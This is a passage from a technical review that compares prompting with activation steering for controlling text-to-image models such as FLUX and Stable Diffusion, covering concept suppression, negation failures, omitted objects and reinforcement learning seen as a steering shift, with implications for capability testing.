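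Zeng and colleagues also looked for concepts that belong to only one medium. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language gave people in images more formal clothes. A vector for image resolution, computed from pictures, changed how much detail the model wrote and led it to mention blurriness. The vector for camera angle comes closest to a purely visual direction. It worked well on pictures but never changed the model's most likely word. Yet a prompt can include "seen from above", so a visual direction may have little effect on a model's writing even though words for it exist.

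These results make it plausible that text and pictures share much of the same structure for concepts with names. They don't show that prompts can produce the steered pictures, because the judge compared those pictures with unsteered ones and not with pictures from a prompt such as "a happy chef". All eight concepts had names from the start, and the researchers made the picture pairs by giving an image editor written instructions, so the experiment could not test a quality that nobody can name. The researchers remark that purely visual concepts are hard to find, since almost any concept has words associated with it.

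### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with directions that nobody has named. Researchers could draw 100 at random from those that *ELROND* or a sparse autoencoder finds in one model, and discard only those whose effect people can't recognise in new pictures. They could also take directions from the interface of Deckers and colleagues, which suggests changes by moving a prompt's encoding towards the encodings of random characters. But those directions lead towards real strings of tokens, so the test would be more likely to find that prompts can reach them.

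For each direction, the researchers would fix the steering strength in advance and make pictures with and without the vector, using several starting prompts and seeds. They would then search for a phrase that makes the same change when added to any of the starting prompts. The method of Buchnick and colleagues, which has a fixed budget of 60 candidates, would suit this well. The researchers would give the vision-language model pairs of pictures, before and after steering, instead of a single target. They would also run a separate search with the same budget that allows any string of tokens, so they could report results for natural language and other strings separately.

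People would judge the best phrase on starting prompts and seeds that the search had not used. They might see four before-and-after pairs, three made with the vector and one with the phrase, and try to pick the odd one out. If they were right only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, the phrase would be indistinguishable from the vector. A phrase could fail this test just because it also changes the background, so the judges should also say whether it makes the main change. Their answers would measure whether the phrase reaches the concept, while the odd-one-out test is closer to measuring whether it gives the same distribution of images.

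As the results of PEZ show, the study would also need 100 directions whose names, such as "watercolour", are known but hidden from the search. Suppose the search found good phrases for 40 of the unnamed directions. If it also found good phrases for only 40 of the named ones, the failures would reflect the limits of the search. If it found them for 90 of the named ones, that would be real evidence that ordinary prompting can't reach many meaningful directions, though a larger search budget might still find phrases for some of them.

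Success would be easier to interpret than failure. If the search found phrases for all 59 directions drawn at random from a collection, we could be 95% confident that it would find one for at least 95% of the directions in that collection. Buchnick and colleagues needed a little over six minutes to test 60 descriptions with three pictures each. Using 30 pictures each would take only about an hour per direction on the same hardware.

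## What this means for control by prompt or by edited representation

Nobody has yet run a search to show how many of a model's concept directions can be matched by a phrase. People who make images still have to choose between rewording a prompt and editing the model's vectors, and the two methods have different requirements and weaknesses.

### What each kind of control requires

Anyone who can use a text-to-image model can write a prompt, and the same prompt will work to varying degrees in other models. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so only those who run the model can do it, such as the company that hosts it or someone who has downloaded its weights.

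Editing a representation also requires prompts or other material from which to compute the vector. For a concept with a name, pairs of prompts are enough, and Konovalova and colleagues needed only about 8 to 16 minutes on one data-centre GPU to prepare their method, SHIFT, for a new concept. The vector works only in the same model or a closely related one. One computed in FLUX.1-schnell worked nearly as well in its slower counterpart, FLUX.1-dev. If prompts express an effect badly, steering towards it requires example pictures or a way of scoring pictures, and more computing. In *SteeringDiffusion*, for instance, Wu and Summa (2026) trained a small steering network on artworks in the style they wanted.

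### Leaving something out

Prompts are particularly unreliable at keeping things out of a picture. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on requests such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", using detection software to check whether the picture contained a cup and whether the cup was red. Nine models did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. For colour, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. Of all the statements that failed, whether positive or negated, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden.

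Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, which used pairs of prompts that differed in a negation. In a sample of pictures that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image made from the negated prompts, people still saw the unwanted object or attribute 87% of the time.

These failures have more to do with wording than with reachability, since a user who wants a cup that isn't red can write "a blue cup". Gautam and colleagues found that open models did best when the negated prompt used an ordinary opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean". But rewording is up to the user, and SHIFT is meant for cases where a company that hosts a model wants to keep a concept out of pictures whatever its users type.

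SHIFT subtracts a concept's vector from the text stream after each of the 19 FLUX.1 blocks that keep text and image separate, using a different vector for each token position. It also adjusts the CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt. In the blocks, the strength varies with the prompt:

α = γ · η · c,

where γ is a base strength, c measures how similar CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the concept are, and η rises when a linear classifier detects the concept in the current activations. Prompts unrelated to the concept therefore receive little or no steering in the blocks.

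Konovalova and colleagues tested SHIFT on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. In pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, detection software flagged 612 exposed body parts without steering and 105 with it. With the best of the methods that change the model's weights, it flagged 342. On 5,000 ordinary captions, steering barely lowered the CLIP similarity between picture and caption, from 31.59 to 31.50. Only 72 of the 4,703 prompts referred to nudity in any form. On the others, detections in FLUX.1-dev fell by about 73%, so the steering vector doesn't depend on a particular word in the prompt.

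A vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy lowered the CLIP similarity between Snoopy pictures and their prompts from 28.0 to 14.4, but lowered it by at most 1.3 points for five other subjects, including Mickey Mouse and ordinary dogs. A vector for Van Gogh's style reduced the share of pictures that an AI judge recognised as being in his style from 80% to 20%.

The evidence that SHIFT can also add concepts is weaker. It consists of example pictures in which SHIFT added a smile, changed a woman into a man, or made an old person young. When SHIFT suppresses a concept in a hosted service, the concept remains in the model's weights.

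### Fine steps, high strengths and local edits

Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) point out in *Measured Sliders* that a prompt such as "slightly brighter" gives a direction but no amount. They tried to move the light in FLUX.1-dev's pictures gradually from one side to the other. An ordered series of prompts moved it fairly steadily in 64.4% of cases. Their sliders, trained on a measurement of the light, did so in 99.8% and changed the rest of the scene less.

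Those sliders make small changes to the weights, so they aren't steering vectors. An earlier method that uses directions in the text encoding reached only 20.3%, far below the series of prompts. A continuous coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee finer control. The side the light comes from is a matter of position, which single vectors have also represented badly in other experiments.

Steering works better for styles. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports that a cyberpunk style in FLUX.1-schnell grew steadily stronger as the steering coefficient rose, while the images kept their main content. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for a nonlinear method.

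Wu and Summa more than tripled the shift towards Art Nouveau in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by raising the style strength from 0.5 to 1.5, but this lowered the similarity to the unsteered picture from 0.974 to 0.867. Their network computes a different adjustment for each prompt. A single fixed direction achieved only about 69% of the network's style shift at the same similarity, so one direction can fall short for styles as well as for concepts that follow curves.

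The trade-off is harsher for small objects. Konovalova and colleagues used SHIFT to remove glasses, hats and smiles, which appeared in about 85% of the pictures without steering. They then compared the rest of each picture with its unsteered version, using DINOv2, for which 1 means no difference:

| Base strength | Pictures that still show the object | Similarity of the rest of the picture |
|---|---|---|
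| 10 | 79.5% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 72.1% | 0.65 |
| 30 | 49.1% | 0.54 |

Even at the highest strength, the object remained in half the pictures, although much of the rest had changed. Too much steering can also destroy what the user asked for. Without an upper limit on c, suppressing nudity sometimes removed the whole person.

A user can specify in a prompt that only the person on the left should wear a hat, though the generated image doesn't always match. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead add a vector only to chosen patches, as Surkov and colleagues did with sparse autoencoder features.

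### Objects that the prompt names and the picture omits

Image models sometimes leave out something the prompt names. Baek, Lew and colleagues looked for signs of this inside FLUX.1-dev in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (ICML 2026). They studied attention keys, the vectors that help determine how strongly other tokens attend to a given token.

Researchers used prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", recorded the keys for each object's word, and noted whether each object appeared in the final picture. Linear classifiers trained on keys from the middle denoising steps distinguished missing objects from present ones with up to 91.0% accuracy. Early in generation, the classifiers rated every object as missing, and their ratings changed as the objects took shape.

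The steering vector is the average key for missing objects minus the average key for present ones. The team added it to the keys of the chosen words in 300 of the model's 1,368 attention heads, during the first half of the denoising steps. It might seem that this would keep the object out, but it made the object more likely to appear. Baek and colleagues suggest that strengthening the signal for a missing object prompts the rest of the network to draw it. The table gives the share of pictures that passed a check for all the requested objects:

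| Number of objects | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Random direction | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Omission direction | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Opposite of the omission direction | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With six objects, a random direction gives more than half of the improvement, so part of the benefit may come just from disturbing these keys. A test on individual words provides better evidence for the omission direction. The researchers regenerated 100 pictures that were each missing an object. Steering the missing object's word restored the object in 70 cases, while steering the words for objects already in the picture restored it in only 14. The method sometimes draws extra copies of an object.

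The omission direction is the same for every object, unlike the vectors that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted to pictures of each target, so it can't contain the appearance of a particular object such as a toaster. The model must therefore already have been able to draw the toaster that was missing from its first picture.

Another seed might have produced the toaster, so the result doesn't show that no prompt could produce it. If every six-object prompt had an 18% chance of success with each seed, four seeds would give at least one correct picture 55% of the time.

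### Reinforcement learning as a constant shift

Developers often train an image model further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The score may measure, for example, how legible the text in a picture is or how much people would like the picture. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the improvement comes from a constant shift in the model's activations.

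The researchers froze the original model and added a fixed vector to every token after each block. They fitted the vectors to make the frozen model's output match that of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors differed between blocks, between text and image, and between early and late steps, but not between prompts or seeds. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the extra weights trained by reinforcement learning.

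Across six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in score from reinforcement learning. For text rendering, reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.344 and the vectors raised it by 0.325. The usual steering method, which averages the differences in activations, recovered only 21.5% of that gain. Vectors trained directly on the score slightly exceeded the original gain, and raters found the pictures about equally good.

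A constant vector can't contain the words that each prompt asks for. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it works mainly by changing what the picture's patches read from the text. Suppose that a patch gives a share m of its attention to the text, and that every text key moves by the same vector δ. The new share m′ satisfies

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q · δ / √d),

where q is the patch's query, the vector it compares with the keys, and d is its number of dimensions. If m is 20%, it rises to 33% when the exponential factor is 2 and falls to 11% when the factor is ½. Queries depend on the patch and the prompt, so the same shift has different effects. The real model is more complicated, because it normalises its vectors before attention and so makes the shift differ between tokens. When Meral and colleagues made the patches read the unsteered text keys and values instead, only 20.5% of the gain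 in text rendering remained.

They also compared the vectors with simpler changes that apply equally to every prompt:

| Change | Gain in text rendering | Gain in preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | +0.324 | +1.43 |
| Stronger guidance | +0.040 | −0.05 |
| Extra words in the prompt | +0.011 | +0.06 |

The extra words were phrases such as "with clear, legible text", so an improvement can be easy to name even though asking for it has almost no effect. A limited vocabulary is probably not the only reason. Meral and colleagues cite another method that fits a single prompt token, which need not match any word, and that token recovered only 7% to 32% of the gains. However, they tried only fixed additions, and rewriting each prompt separately might work better.

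Meral and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. To support this, they took prompts on which the original model had failed with three seeds and tried a fourth. The model succeeded on 14.9% of them, so it already had the ability but was unreliable, and the vectors raised the success rate to about 78%.

But constant vectors can also add information. The team took versions of FLUX.1-dev trained on pictures of six fictional people and fitted vectors to imitate those versions. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, although they could produce the right general look with the wrong identity.

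### Two consequences for testing

A concept that prompts fail to produce may still be present inside the model. Prompt tests give only a lower limit on what the model can draw, because they measure how often the tested prompts work. A report that a model can't draw something should therefore state how many wordings and seeds the tester tried. Steering with a vector can provide further evidence, but only if the vector couldn't have supplied the concept itself. If developers have deliberately removed a concept, its absence under ordinary prompts does not prove that the internal representation is gone.

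A concept produced by steering may also be unavailable to users who can only type prompts. The best evidence here is legible text, which the steering vectors improved greatly and the obvious prompt words hardly improved. The theorem about exact internal states in language models doesn't establish this. Steering PixArt also often gave stronger styles than direct prompts did, so a test based on steered pictures could overstate what users will see.

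The right test depends on who has access to the model's weights. If anyone can download them, steering results are relevant to what the public can do with the model. For a hosted service, testers need to type prompts into the complete system, including any program that rewrites the prompts.

### Open models and closed ones

All these steering results come from open models, mainly the FLUX and Stable Diffusion families. Outsiders can compare the pictures that the leading closed image generators produce, but they can't inspect the internals to check whether the same directions exist there or have the same effects.

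Gautam and colleagues tested how well image models follow negation in prompts. Their score is how strongly software detects something in a picture whose prompt asks for it, minus how strongly it detects the same thing in a picture whose prompt rules it out. A perfect score is 1. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Midjourney v7, another closed model, did no better than the open ones. GPT-Image-1.5 may have scored higher because of its text encoder, its training or a program that rewrites prompts, but researchers can't tell which from the pictures alone. They also couldn't set the seed for GPT-Image-1.5, so the two pictures in each pair differed in their starting noise as well as their prompts.
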